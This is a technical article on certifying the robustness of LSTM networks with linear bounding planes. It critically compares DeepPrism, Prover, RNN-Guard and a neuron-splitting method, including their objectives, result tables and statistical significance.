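The first threshold applies to every surface. If a sound upper plane has rises a and b, its highest corner is (|a| + |b|)/2 above its centre, and a flat plane at the height of that corner is also sound. Flattening the plane therefore raises the centre by no more than the larger rise. This adds at most α times the larger rise to the objective and removes 2(1 − α) times the larger rise. When α is below 2/3, the reduction is always greater, so the best upper plane is flat, and so is the best lower plane. These planes lie at the largest and smallest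 values of the gate product, as in interval arithmetic.

A similar argument covers the middle range. If one rise is larger than the other, reducing the larger one by a small amount and lifting the centre by half that amount keeps the plane sound. This always improves the objective when α is below 0.8. At α = 0.674, every plane that the printed formula selects therefore has rises of equal size in the two directions, for any gate product.

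Lin and colleagues describe the area term differently in their introduction. There, the second quantity is the difference between the highest value of the upper plane and the lowest value of the lower plane:

```
minimise   α · height + (1 − α) · ( max U − min L )
```

This version limits the range of outputs that the planes allow, addressing the same weakness as RNN-Guard's support domain. It also correctly selects the exact plane for the affine function whenever α is above zero, because steepening an upper plane towards the true slope lowers its centre without raising its highest corner.

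The versions give very different results for σ(x) tanh(y) in the unit square. These are the heights at the centre when each plane satisfies the constraints everywhere, with α at 0.674 for the two mixed objectives:

| Method | Lower plane | Upper plane | Height of the prism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume only | 0.190 | 0.294 | 0.103 |
| Height and output range (introduction) | 0.190 | 0.296 | 0.106 |
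| Height and corner sum (printed objective) | 0 | 0.405 | 0.405 |
| Plain interval | 0 | 0.557 | 0.557 |

The objective as printed gives a flat lower plane and the upper plane 0.152x + 0.152y + 0.253. The resulting prism is almost four times as high as the smallest one. The version of the objective in the introduction gives a prism only about 3% higher than the smallest. Two lower planes tie under this version, and it selects 0.381y, which has the smaller output range.

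Random constraint points would make the printed objective even looser. At 0.674, tilting a plane improves the objective only if the plane meets the surface very close to a corner. With 100 uniformly random points, about four in five rectangles contain no point close enough. For those rectangles, the linear program would return two flat planes, and shifting them until they are sound would produce the plain interval.

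A verifier with such planes should do worse than Prover on small perturbations, but DeepPrism's reported results are at least as good as Prover's in every comparison. The program that produced those results therefore probably uses a different objective from the printed one. It may use the output range from the introduction, or average the corner distances instead of adding them. Averaging over each plane's four corners would reduce the thresholds from 2/3 and 0.8 to 1/3 and 1/2, and the affine function would then get its exact plane at 0.674.

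Lin and colleagues link to a public code repository, so anyone with the program can check which objective it implements by giving it an affine function with unequal rises. The program will return planes with equal rises and a visible gap if it implements the printed objective at 0.674, and the function itself if it implements either alternative.

### Results on images

Lin and colleagues compared DeepPrism with Prover and RNN-Guard, using a single plane on each side. For each setting, they drew 100 random test inputs, skipped those that the network misclassified, and counted any verification that took more than 120 seconds as a failure. These are the results for handwritten digits at a radius of 0.012, with the running times in seconds:

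| Frames | Layers | Units | RNN-Guard | Prover | DeepPrism | RNN-Guard time | Prover time | DeepPrism time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 32 | 40% | 45% | 83% | 5.84 | 1.47 | 1.79 |
| 4 | 2 | 32 | 25% | 49% | 68% | 11.83 | 3.02 | 3.57 |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 20% | 25% | 59% | 17.71 | 4.56 | 5.25 |
| 4 | 1 | 64 | 53% | 81% | 88% | 11.60 | 2.84 | 3.15 |
| 4 | 1 | 128 | 62% | 86% | 93% | 22.84 | 5.46 | 6.18 |
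| 7 | 1 | 32 | 7% | 14% | 53% | 10.89 | 2.70 | 3.03 |

With only 100 inputs per setting, some of these differences could be due to chance. If the two verifiers were tested on different random inputs, a gap of up to about 14 percentage points would be unremarkable when both scores are near 50%, as would a gap of up to about 8 points when both are near 90%. By this standard, DeepPrism's lead over Prover is clear in all four networks with 32 units, where it ranges from 19 to 39 points. The two seven-point leads, with 64 and 128 units, could be due to chance.

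If both verifiers were tested on the same inputs, smaller gaps can be statistically significant, because the test uses only the inputs on which they disagree. In the most favourable case, DeepPrism certifies everything that Prover certifies, plus a few more. Six extra inputs would then be significant at the conventional 5% level, but five would not. The seven-point leads could therefore be significant, but checking this would require the results for individual images.

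DeepPrism leads RNN-Guard by at least 31 points in every row, far more than the noise. Prover leads RNN-Guard by only five points both with one layer of 32 units and with three layers, so these figures do not establish which of the two is better on those networks.

A large lead can also come from a weak baseline. In the original tests by Ryou and colleagues, single-plane Prover certified 89%, 73% and 65% at a radius of 0.010 for networks with one, two and three layers of 32 units. In tests by Lin and colleagues with the same layer counts and sizes, it certified 45%, 49% and 25% at a radius of 0.012. These results do not contradict each other, because certified accuracy can fall steeply as the radius grows and the networks were probably trained separately.

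The two-layer baseline looks sound. Ryou and colleagues report 39% for their two-layer network at 0.013, and interpolating linearly between their two figures gives about 50% at 0.012, close to the 49% that Lin and colleagues measured. The one-layer and three-layer networks have no such check, and Prover's scores on them are 44 and 40 points lower than in the original experiments. Running DeepPrism on the original networks at 0.010 would show how much of its largest leads comes from better planes.

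### Results on speech and film reviews

The speech tests use short spoken commands and digits, and the verifier again has to bound the audio preprocessing as well as the LSTM. In the film review tests, the attacker can change the numbers that represent the words.

| Data | Perturbation | RNN-Guard | Prover | DeepPrism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech commands | −100 dB | 20% | 44% | 46% |
| Speech commands | −95 dB | 6% | 28% | 29% |
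| Speech commands | −90 dB | 0% | 14% | 14% |
| Speech commands | −85 dB | 0% | 6% | 8% |
| Speech commands | −80 dB | 0% | 3% | 3% |
| Spoken digits | −100 dB | 51% | 97% | 97% |
| Spoken digits | −95 dB | 39% | 90% | 90% |
| Spoken digits | −90 dB | 27% | 86% | 88% |
| Spoken digits | −85 dB | 11% | 81% | 84% |
| Spoken digits | −80 dB | 0% | 70% | 72% |
| Film reviews | 0.05 | 51% | 77% | 84% |
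| Film reviews | 0.07 | 39% | 48% | 59% |
| Film reviews | 0.09 | 27% | 27% | 28% |
| Film reviews | 0.11 | 11% | 11% | 16% |
| Film reviews | 0.13 | 0% | 10% | 12% |
| Film reviews | 0.15 | 0% | 0% | 2% |

On speech, DeepPrism is never more than three points ahead of Prover, which is within the noise even under the most favourable assumptions. Its lead over the five noise levels averages 1.0 point on commands and 1.4 points on digits. On film reviews, the leads of 7 and 11 points at the two smallest radii could be real if both verifiers ran on the same reviews, but they are within the noise if the samples were separate. The other four leads are too small to distinguish from noise.

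Still, of the 22 comparisons with Prover, including those on images, DeepPrism wins 18 and ties four. Its planes are therefore unlikely to be worse overall, although the comparisons are not independent, since many share a network and perhaps the same inputs.

The Prover baseline is easier to trust on spoken digits than on images. Its 86% at −90 dB and 70% at −80 dB match the figures Ryou and colleagues published for single-plane Prover, so the comparison probably uses the same network and recordings or reuses the published figures. DeepPrism scores two percentage points higher at both decibel levels.

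The small gain is surprising because the spoken-digit network in the original Prover experiments has two LSTM layers and its recordings average nearly 15 frames, so better planes could reduce the error at many steps. On images, DeepPrism's lead was largest on the network with the most frames. The preprocessing may account for part of the difference, because bounding the square and the logarithm introduces errors before the first gate product, and neither verifier can remove them through its choice of gate planes. Lin and colleagues do not test this explanation.

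On speech commands at −100 dB, DeepPrism took 15.06 seconds, Prover 18.06 and RNN-Guard 57.12. On film reviews at 0.05, DeepPrism took 22.84 seconds, Prover 22.15 and RNN-Guard 57.12. DeepPrism's extra criterion therefore adds little or nothing to the running time.

RNN-Guard's average time on spoken digits reached 112 seconds at −85 dB, close to the 120-second limit, so some of its failures there may be due to timeouts and not loose bounds. Its film-review results also look like a copying error, which makes the comparison on that task unreliable. The accuracies of 51%, 39%, 27%, 11% and 0% are identical to those for spoken digits, in the same order, and two of the four running times match those for speech commands to the hundredth of a second.

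Lin and colleagues do not report certified accuracy for the volume-only objective, so their results cannot separate the effect of the area term from the effects of exact integration and the constraint points. They probably have part of the answer already, because their search over α included α = 1, which removes the area term. Publishing the average margin bounds at α = 1 and α = 0.674 would show how much the area term contributes.

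## Mixing several planes for each gate product

The volume and surface area criteria both select a plane by its shape over the whole rectangle, before it is known which perturbed inputs are hardest to certify. Prover's second version instead prepares several sound planes for each side of each gate product, then searches for the combination that gives the highest margin bound.

### Why the tightest planes can give a poor margin bound

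The margin bound depends on the gaps between planes and surfaces only at the input where the final linear expression is lowest, but the volume between a plane and its surface weights every point of the rectangle equally, including combinations of x and y that the network never produces.

In the one-cell example by Ryou and colleagues, i₂ and g₂ both equal 0.5x + 1, so they always move together. Here are two sound lower planes for the cell state c₂, the first of which is the printed one:

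```
c₂ ≥ 0.07 i₂ + 0.27 g₂ + 0.09
c₂ ≥ 0.18 i₂ + 0.38 g₂ − 0.13
```

Both planes have height 0.43 at the centre of the rectangle, so they leave the same volume between plane and surface. But at x = 1.2, where the true margin is smallest, the first plane is 0.13 below c₂ and the second is less than 0.001 below it. Using the second plane and keeping the other three printed planes raises the margin bound from −0.10 to −0.07.

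The swap also moves the lowest point of the linear expression from x = 1.2 to x = −1.2. The best plane for one gate product therefore depends on the planes chosen for all the others, so choosing each plane separately can't reliably find it. Ryou and colleagues call this approach greedy, and cite earlier work on ReLU networks in which choosing the smallest gap at each neuron gave less precise results than adapting the choice to the property being proved.

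*Fastened CROWN* (2019) shows that, for networks without gates, tighter bounding lines are guaranteed not to worsen CROWN's output bound if an extra condition called self-consistency holds. It also shows that, even without this condition, a lower line with a fixed slope should always be as high as possible and an upper line with a fixed slope as low as possible. Prover's shift already does this for planes, so only the slopes remain to be chosen.

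### Candidate planes and learned weights

Prover cuts the rectangle along both diagonals into four triangles. It then fits five lower and five upper planes, one pair for the whole rectangle and one for each triangle, using the linear program and shift described earlier. The objective for a triangle counts distances only at points inside that triangle, but the finished plane must be sound on the whole rectangle.

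Ryou and colleagues introduce the triangles to make sampling more effective, since samples from a smaller region are less likely to miss an outlier. The triangles also produce planes with different slopes. Each candidate lower plane is roughly the sound plane that is highest at the centroid of its triangle, and each candidate upper plane is roughly the one that is lowest there.

The verifier combines the five lower candidates L₀ to L₄ into one plane, and does the same for the upper candidates with separate weights:

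```
L(x, y)  =  Σ_k λ_k L_k(x, y)          λ_k ≥ 0 ,   Σ_k λ_k = 1

λ_k  =  exp(w_k) / Σ_j exp(w_j)
```

The second line is the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers w into positive weights that sum to one. The verifier can therefore adjust the w's freely without ever violating the constraints. For each rival label, the search runs as follows:

1. Start from random values of w for every gate product and both sides.
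2. Form the mixed planes and compute the margin bound by backsubstitution.
3. If the bound is positive, stop. The true label provably beats this rival.
4. Otherwise, compute how the bound would change with each w and adjust all of them to raise it. This is gradient descent on the negative of the margin bound.
5. Return to stage 2, for up to 100 rounds.

A network with two layers of 32 units reading four frames has 768 gate products, so this search adjusts 768 × 2 × 5 = 7,680 numbers while the network's own weights stay fixed. An input that is hard to certify takes a lot of computation, because the search runs for all 100 rounds and different rivals may need different mixtures.

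### Why the average is sound

Suppose every candidate is below the gate product h throughout the rectangle. Then for any point in it,

```
Σ_k λ_k L_k(x, y)   ≤   Σ_k λ_k h(x, y)   =   h(x, y)
```

The inequality needs the weights to be non-negative, and the equality needs them to sum to one. The same argument works for upper planes with the inequality reversed. Gradient descent can therefore stop at any round, or fail to find good weights, without invalidating a certificate.

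Lin and colleagues' printed formula for DeepPrism's version requires only that the weights sum to one, which does not guarantee a sound bound. With weights 2 and −1, the sound lower planes 0.381y and 0 from the unit square would combine into 0.762y, which is above the surface at (0, 1). Lin and colleagues refer to Ryou and colleagues for the details of the optimisation, so their program probably uses non-negative weights too.

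The argument also fails if a candidate holds only on its own triangle. In the earlier example of σ(x) tanh(y) on the unit square, the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1) cuts the square into two triangles. On the triangle where y is at most x, 0.5y is a sound lower plane. Averaging it equally with 0.381y, which is sound on the whole square, gives about 0.44y. At (0, 1) this average is about 0.44, which is above the surface's height of 0.381. Any positive weight on 0.5y puts the mixed plane above the surface at that point. A verifier that uses planes valid on only one piece has to treat the pieces as separate cases.

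Requiring soundness on the whole rectangle limits what mixing can achieve. An average of planes is itself a single plane, so it cannot match the surface's curvature, and by volume it can never be tighter than the ideal single plane.

"Multi-plane approximation" chooses the slopes of a single plane by their effect on the margin. Lin and colleagues nevertheless attribute the improvement to "a closer approximation to the curve surface". Keeping all the lower planes and taking the highest at each point would fit the surface more closely, but it would give the verifier several lower bounds per neuron, which DeepPoly avoids.

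### The one-cell example

Ryou and colleagues report that mixing planes raises the margin bound in their example from −0.11 (−0.10 as recomputed earlier) to 0.01, which certifies the input.

For the lower bound on h₂, the five candidates contain only two different planes. The whole rectangle and two of the triangles give the first, and the other two triangles give the second. With the other printed planes held fixed, they lead to these bounds:

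| Lower plane for h₂ | Resulting bound on h₂ − h₁ | Lowest value | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04o₂ + 0.46c₂ + 0.01 | −0.036x − 0.057 | −0.10 | x = 1.2 |
| 0.13o₂ + 0.63c₂ − 0.17 | 0.038x − 0.074 | −0.12 | x = −1.2 |
| 51% of the first, 49% of the second | −0.065 | −0.065 | Everywhere |

The mixture does better than either plane because the planes are weakest at opposite ends of the input range. The bound from one plane slopes down and the bound from the other slopes up, so averaging them cancels the slope. Using only the better plane would have left the bound at −0.10.

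This mixture does not certify the input, even if the verifier also changes c₂'s lower plane. At x = 0, the printed upper planes for unit 1 allow h₁ to reach 0.305, while the lower planes for unit 2, including the alternative for c₂ given above, guarantee only h₂ ≥ 0.248. Any linear bound built from these planes is therefore at most −0.057 at x = 0. To reach a positive bound, the verifier also has to change the planes for unit 1.

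Suitable planes do exist. The following four are sound over the ranges that the variables actually cover:

```
h₂ ≥  0.085 o₂ + 0.545 c₂ − 0.08        c₂ ≥ 0.158 i₂ + 0.358 g₂ − 0.086
h₁ ≤ −0.02 o₁  + 0.60 c₁  + 0.08        c₁ ≤ 0.05 i₁  + 0.30 g₁  + 0.23
```

The first is an equal mixture of the two printed candidates, and the second gives 80% of the weight to the alternative plane for c₂. Backsubstitution gives h₂ − h₁ ≥ 0.021 − 0.007x, which is never below 0.013. This supports the reported figure of 0.01, although Prover may have used different planes.

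Not all of the gain comes from mixing. The printed planes are described as optimal by volume, which is true of h₂'s lower plane but not of c₁'s upper plane. The printed upper plane for c₁ has height 0.25 at the centre of its rectangle, while the new one has height 0.23. A better linear-program fit could have improved the printed plane without any learned weights.

### How much Prover gains

On the four-frame image networks with 32 hidden units per layer, Ryou and colleagues obtained these results for the first 100 correctly classified images:

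| LSTM layers | Radius | Single plane | Mixed planes | Seconds per image, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.010 | 73% | 92% | 29.1 |
| 3 | 0.010 | 65% | 95% | 43.1 |
| 2 | 0.013 | 39% | 89% | Shown only in a graph |

With two layers, increasing the radius from 0.010 to 0.013 lowers the share of images verified by 34 percentage points for the single-plane version and by only 3 for the mixed version. At the larger radius, at least 50 of the 100 images were robust but the single-plane version could not verify them. A mixture is still one plane per side, so most of that failure must have come from the choice of slopes and its effects on later steps rather than from an unavoidable limit of flat bounds.

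At a radius of 0.010, mixing planes raises the three-layer network's score more than the two-layer network's, and the three-layer network ends up slightly ahead. With single planes it scored lower, and adding the third layer seemed to make certification harder. The three-point difference between the mixed scores is too small to show that the deeper network is more robust, but the change in order shows that single-plane scores can be a poor way to compare the robustness of two networks.

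Mixing took about five times as long as using single planes in the radius search described earlier, so it makes sense to try single planes first and mix only when they fail.

### Eight ways to divide the rectangle

Lin and colleagues apply the same idea in DeepPrism, but compare eight ways of dividing the rectangle. As in Prover, the plane for the whole rectangle is always one of the candidates. These are the results for the image network with two layers, with times in seconds at a radius of 0.014:

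| Division | Certified at 0.014 | Time | Certified at 0.020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two triangles, "up" | 68% | 12.13 | 18% |
| Two triangles, "down" | 72% | 13.68 | 18% |
| Four triangles | 72% | 16.87 | 20% |
| Two rectangles, "vertical" | 54% | 19.62 | 7% |
| Two rectangles, "horizontal" | 86% | 17.26 | 28% |
| Four rectangles | 93% | 19.74 | 54% |
| Nine rectangles | 95% | 33.09 | 57% |
| Sixteen rectangles | 96% | 38.69 | 64% |

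Single-plane DeepPrism certified 68% on a network of this size at the smaller radius of 0.012, in 3.57 seconds. Using four rectangles therefore greatly improves certification, even against a stronger attacker.

The times for nine and sixteen rectangles are doubtful. The nine-rectangle times that Lin and colleagues list are identical, at all six radii, to the four-rectangle times for their three-layer network. The sixteen-rectangle times likewise reappear for the network with 128 units. On the three image networks without such duplicates, nine rectangles took 2.0 to 2.3 times as long as four at this radius, and sixteen took 2.3 to 2.6 times as long. At those ratios, the true times here would be roughly 40 to 46 seconds for nine rectangles and 46 to 51 seconds for sixteen.

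Using more than four rectangles helps little when most images are already certified, but it helps more in harder settings. Sixteen rectangles raised certified accuracy from 39% to 54% on film reviews at a radius of 0.11, and from 71% to 83% on the three-layer image network at a radius of 0.014.

Four rectangles did at least as well as four triangles in all 52 combinations of network and perturbation that Lin and colleagues tested. Ryou and colleagues had found that four triangles, made by cutting along the two diagonals, worked best in their evaluation. Lin and colleagues suggest that rectangles cover the region more uniformly and reduce boundary effects, but they do not test this explanation. Each triangle also covers a quarter of the area, as each rectangle does.

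The difference between DeepPrism and Prover becomes small on the three-layer image network once both mix planes. Lin and colleagues say that the division and the gradient descent "dilute" the influence of the linear program. This would be expected if the slopes are what matter, because the two verifiers' objectives supply different candidate planes, but the choice between them then depends on the margin bound.

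### Why the direction of the cut matters

The two ways of cutting the rectangle in half produce the same number of candidates, but one certifies 86% at a radius of 0.014 and the other 54%. The shape of the gate product partly explains the difference.

For σ(x) tanh(y) on the unit square, the two ideal lower planes are equal along the line x + y = 1. The candidate plane fitted to a piece is 0.381y if the piece's centroid is below this line and 0.176x + 0.557y − 0.176 if it is above. Splitting the range of either x or y puts one centroid on each side of the line, so either split gives the same two lower planes.

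The upper planes differ more. These are the y-coefficients of the best sound upper plane for each half:

| Cut | One half | Other half | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of x divided | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Range of y divided | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.21 |

Dividing the range of y gives the optimiser a much wider choice of slopes because tanh bends more sharply than the sigmoid. The largest second derivative of tanh is 0.77, eight times the sigmoid's 0.096. If the "horizontal" cut divides the range of y, as its name suggests, this would favour it for two of the three gate products in each hidden unit, but not for the third, σ(x) times y, which is linear in y.

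The same reasoning suggests why the two diagonal cuts usually score about the same. A cut along x + y = 1 separates the two lower planes. A cut along the other diagonal puts both centroids on x + y = 1, where the lower planes tie. The reverse is roughly true for upper planes, because the highest pair of opposite corners lies on the other diagonal. Each cut therefore helps one side of the enclosure more than the other.

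However, curvature cannot be the whole explanation, because it should favour the horizontal cut on every network. In the four image networks with a single LSTM layer, the horizontal cut is never more than three percentage points ahead. Its lead reaches 41 points in the two-layer network and 26 in the three-layer network. On speech commands and film reviews, the two cuts are within one point of each other, and on spoken digits at −80 dB the vertical cut leads by 71% to 61%. Depth may amplify a small advantage by feeding tighter intervals into later layers, but that would not explain why the vertical cut does better on spoken digits.

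### When several planes do worse than one

In their published paper, Lin and colleagues write that several planes should theoretically outperform one, and that their experiments confirm it. For four rectangles, their figures agree: the mixed version matches or beats single-plane DeepPrism in all 16 speech and film-review settings. With fewer pieces, it sometimes does clearly worse. Where a cell has two figures, they are for the two directions of the cut:

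| Data | Perturbation | Single plane | Two triangles | Two rectangles | Four rectangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech commands | −100 dB | 46% | 31%, 31% | 50%, 51% | 55% |
| Speech commands | −95 dB | 29% | 18%, 18% | 41%, 41% | 48% |
| Spoken digits | −80 dB | 72% | 70%, 68% | 71%, 61% | 81% |
| Film reviews | 0.09 | 28% | 39%, 42% | 48%, 49% | 61% |
| Film reviews | 0.13 | 12% | 10%, 10% | 10%, 9% | 19% |

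The seven-frame image network shows the same problem. At a radius of 0.011, every way of cutting the rectangle into two pieces certifies 37% or 38%, while a single plane certifies 53% even against the stronger attacker at 0.012. Cutting the rectangle into four pieces certifies 70% or 71% at 0.011.

These losses should not occur if the search works. Giving the whole-rectangle plane a weight of one and the others zero, for every gate product, reproduces the single-plane bound. The best mixture therefore cannot be worse than the single planes if both runs use the same intervals and whole-rectangle planes.

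Timeouts probably don't explain the full 16-point gap, even though mixing is slow and Lin and colleagues count any image that takes more than 120 seconds as a failure. The seven-frame runs with two "up" triangles averaged 11.09 seconds per image. If that average covers all 100 images, at most nine can have reached 120 seconds.

Lin and colleagues do not mention a time limit for speech. The runs with two triangles at −100 dB averaged 214 and 219 seconds, so a 120-second limit cannot have applied to every recording. Sixteen rectangles took more than twice as long and certified 67%, which is also evidence against a time limit as the cause.

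Chance could account for some of the gap. If the single-plane and mixed runs used different random inputs, a difference of 13 or 14 points would be unremarkable at these accuracies, and the gaps of 15 and 16 points are only slightly larger. Chance is less likely to explain the jump from 37% to 70% within the seven-frame results, where the mixed runs probably share their images.

The optimiser is a more likely cause. Prover's search starts from random weights, which may give a much worse bound than the single planes, and runs for only 100 rounds. Backsubstitution also multiplies weights from different time steps together, so gradient descent can get stuck at a combination that no small change improves, even though a better one exists.

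The step size may make this worse. Ryou and colleagues use Adam, a standard form of gradient descent, with a learning rate of 100. Adam's first step changes each parameter by about the learning rate, regardless of the gradient's size. If these parameters are the w's inside the softmax, some rise by 100 and others fall by the same amount. A candidate whose w falls then has about e^−200 times the weight of one whose w rises. Its weight is practically zero, and the softmax gives it almost no gradient to raise that weight again.

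Such a search would tend to select candidates instead of blending them. In the one-cell example, selecting one of h₂'s two planes gives −0.10 or −0.12, while an even blend gives −0.065. Prover's large gains show that the search often succeeds anyway, perhaps because different gate products can select different candidates that balance one another. With only three candidates per side, fewer such combinations are available.

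The intervals are another possible cause. If the verifier computes them from randomly mixed planes, they may be wider than in a single-plane run. Every candidate would then have to cover a larger rectangle, and the whole-rectangle candidate would differ from the plane that the single-plane version used. Lin and colleagues do not say which planes determine the intervals.

Verifiers for ReLU networks use a safer starting point. When a ReLU's input can be either positive or negative, any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is a sound lower bound, so the α-CROWN method adjusts the slopes α directly and needs no candidates. According to *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026), α-CROWN starts from the slopes that the ordinary CROWN heuristic would choose. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* describes DeepPoly as the special case of α-CROWN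 with zero optimisation steps. If the verifier keeps the best bound it has found, further steps cannot loosen that bound.

Prover and DeepPrism could do the same by computing the single-plane bound first, fixing the intervals from that run, and starting the search with nearly all the weight on the whole-rectangle planes. Rerunning the two-triangle experiments this way on the same inputs would show whether the optimiser caused the losses. If the mixed version still certified fewer inputs than the single planes, the fault would have to be elsewhere in the program or in the reported figures.

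## Splitting the reachable set into cases

Even with the best weights, a mixture of planes is still one plane per side, and it must hold over the whole rectangle. A case split removes that requirement. The verifier picks a neuron with interval [l, u] and a split point p inside it, then computes a lower bound on the margin for each of two cases, one with the neuron's value in [l, p] and the other with it in [p, u]. The two cases cover every permitted input, so the verifier can certify the prediction if both bounds are positive. If either bound is not positive, the verifier must split that case again or stop without certifying the prediction.

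### What a split can do that a mixture cannot

For σ(x) tanh(y) on the unit square, the best pair of planes encloses a volume of 0.103. Cutting the range of y at 0.5 and fitting the best pair of planes to each half reduces the total to about 0.045. Cutting the range of x instead gives about 0.075. Either cut halves the error from multiplying two varying quantities, but only the cut in y also shortens the interval over which tanh curves.

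The one-cell example shows the effect on a margin. Its single input x ranges over [−1.2, 1.2], and the printed planes left the margin bound at −0.10 although the prediction is robust. Plain interval arithmetic does worse still, giving −0.30. Yet three cases are enough for plain intervals to certify the prediction, without any planes at all:

| Case | Lowest h₂ | Highest h₁ | Margin bound |
|---|---|---|---|
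| x in [−1.2, 0] | 0.134 | 0 | 0.134 |
| x in [0, 0.5] | 0.370 | 0.174 | 0.195 |
| x in [0.5, 1.2] | 0.449 | 0.434 | 0.015 |

Intervals do not capture the relationship between h₁ and h₂, which rise together over most of the range. Within a short piece of the range, neither can change much, so ignoring the relationship enlarges the computed reachable set only slightly.

This example splits the input, which works because the input is a single number. Halving the range of every pixel in an image would produce far too many cases. Kern, Kleine Büning and Sinz (2022) split inputs in *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification*, but they designed their verifier for networks with few inputs. For images and speech, verifiers usually split neurons inside the network.

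Splitting also avoids a limit on convex enclosures in general. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) proves that even enclosures that bound many neurons jointly are incomplete, however many resources the verifier uses. Dividing the problem into convex pieces is one of the paper's two remedies.

### How the number of cases grows

The standard search is called branch and bound. The verifier keeps a list of unresolved cases. It takes one, splits it, bounds both halves, discards any half with a positive margin bound and adds the rest to the list. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, showed that several earlier verifiers are special cases of this method.

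The cases form a binary tree, and each level can double their number. Ten levels give up to 1,024 cases, and twenty give up to about a million. An LSTM with 32 units reading seven frames has 1,120 quantities that a verifier could split (four pre-activations and one cell state per unit at each step), so trying every combination is infeasible.

In practice the tree can stay much smaller, since the verifier splits further only where a bound is still negative. For ReLU networks, *Learning to Split* (2025) explains that tighter bounds after one split can also show that other neurons no longer change sign, so those neurons don't need to be split.

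Splitting a ReLU's input range at zero removes that neuron's approximation error, because the function is linear on each side. Sigmoid and tanh remain curved on every piece, so splitting reduces their error but does not eliminate it.

### Which neurons to split, and where

Lin and Hong try to spend a small number of splits well. Their method takes POPQORN's linear bounds as its starting point and steps in when those bounds fail:

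1. Draw random sequences from the permitted set and compute an attribution score for each hidden neuron at each time step. The score is a gradient-based version of SHAP, a method for dividing a model's output among the quantities that contributed to it.
2. Keep only neurons whose intervals include both negative and positive values.
3. Rank these by the absolute size of their scores, keep the top few (five in the experiments) and sort them by time step.
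4. Split the earliest one that still crosses zero. In each case, recompute the intervals at all later steps and then the margin bound.
5. If both cases succeed, stop. Otherwise split again, up to a fixed depth.

The limit of 31 splits per configuration fits a full binary tree over five neurons, since 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31. Splitting in time order makes sense because an early split narrows the later intervals, so some later neurons may no longer cross zero.

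The attribution score is a less obvious choice because it measures how much a neuron influences the network's output, not how much error the verifier makes at that neuron. Splitting an influential neuron gains almost nothing if its bounds are already tight.

For ReLU, the split point is zero. For tanh and sigmoid, Lin and Hong choose the point that minimises the total area between the upper and lower lines on the two pieces:

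```
P(p)  =  ∫ from l to p [ upper₁(v) − lower₁(v) ] dv  +  ∫ from p to u [ upper₂(v) − lower₂(v) ] dv
```

This can be far from zero. Take tanh on [−0.5, 3], with the least-area lines on each piece:

| Split point | Total area |
|---|---|
| None | 2.04 |
| 0 | 1.23 |
| 1.25 (the middle) | 0.38 |
| 0.97 (the best) | 0.31 |

Splitting at zero leaves nearly all of the curve's bend in the right-hand piece. The interval's midpoint is close to the best place to split here.

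However, the area formula treats one activation at a time, so it measures only part of the error in a gate product. In Cert-RNN's operation-by-operation bounds on the unit square, the sigmoid contributed 0.003 to the gap and the multiplication contributed 0.088. Splitting the sigmoid's range in two would roughly halve the multiplication's contribution, but the formula includes only the sigmoid's.

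### A smaller area can give a worse margin

Lin and Hong state that their rule "never loosens the abstraction". They argue that choosing p = l or p = u amounts to not splitting, so the minimum area over all p cannot exceed the unsplit area. This argument is correct for the area at that neuron, but it does not apply to the margin bound.

A tiny ReLU network shows this. Let the input x lie in [−1, 0.9] and let the margin be ReLU(x) + 0.5, whose minimum is 0.5. DeepPoly uses 0 as the lower line for the ReLU because the interval extends further below zero than above it. This gives a lower bound of 0.5 on the margin, which is exact.

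Splitting at zero reduces the area between the lines from 0.855 to 0. In the positive case the ReLU equals x, so the margin becomes x + 0.5. If the verifier minimises this over the original input box, as ordinary backsubstitution does, it gets a bound of −0.5 at x = −1 and can no longer certify the prediction, even though the ReLU is now represented exactly. That input is outside the positive case, but the linear expression does not exclude it.

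Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, describe the underlying problem: linear bound propagation has no way to pass on the constraint that defines a case, so a plain neuron split may not tighten the bound at all. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) repairs this with a multiplier. In the case z ≥ p, the quantity z − p is never negative, so for any β ≥ 0

```
m  ≥  m − β (z − p)
```

The verifier bounds the right-hand side instead of m and adjusts β to make that bound as high as possible. Every non-negative β gives a sound bound. In the example, β = 1 gives x + 0.5 − x = 0.5, which restores the exact bound.

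Another safeguard is to keep the old slopes. Akinwande and colleagues, who study neural networks that steer physical systems, prove that the enclosures of the two pieces then fit inside the original one. A lower plane has to stay below the surface at fewer points on a smaller piece, so with its slopes fixed it can sit at least as high as before. If every plane in the network keeps its slopes, the coefficients in the final expression stay the same and its constant cannot get worse, so neither can the margin bound. Kern and colleagues also added a step to their verifier to ensure that smaller sub-problems never get looser bounds.

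A split also constrains earlier neurons, since assuming that a neuron is positive rules out some of the values that feed it. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) carries this constraint backwards through the network to tighten the earlier neurons' intervals, which forward propagation alone would leave unchanged.

Lin and Hong's printed procedure has none of these safeguards, although their program may. The harm is limited because splitting starts only after the unsplit verifier has failed, so a looser bound wastes time but cannot lose a certificate already obtained. The printed recursion also has a related flaw in that it splits both cases again when only one has failed, and then requires all the new cases to succeed. It should set aside the case it has already proved.

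### LSTM results by sequence length

Lin and Hong tested the method on small LSTMs for handwritten digits, using the first 50 images. They did not remove misclassified images, and they certify whatever label the network predicts for the original image, so they can certify a wrong label. Each frame may change by up to ε in L2 distance, the square root of the summed squared changes.

For each image, the unsplit verifier tries radii from 0.005 to 0.1 in steps of 0.001, a sweep modelled on earlier work by Li, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Towards an effective and interpretable refinement approach for DNN verification*. At the first radius where it fails, the splitting method takes over. An image counts as recovered if splitting certifies it at that radius. These are the recovered images out of those that failed somewhere in the sweep:

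| Frames | 4 units | 8 units | 16 units | 32 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 of 44 | 22 of 40 | 23 of 27 | 14 of 16 |
| 2 | 19 of 50 | 38 of 49 | 32 of 43 | 23 of 34 |
| 4 | 24 of 50 | 23 of 50 | 24 of 50 | 18 of 50 |
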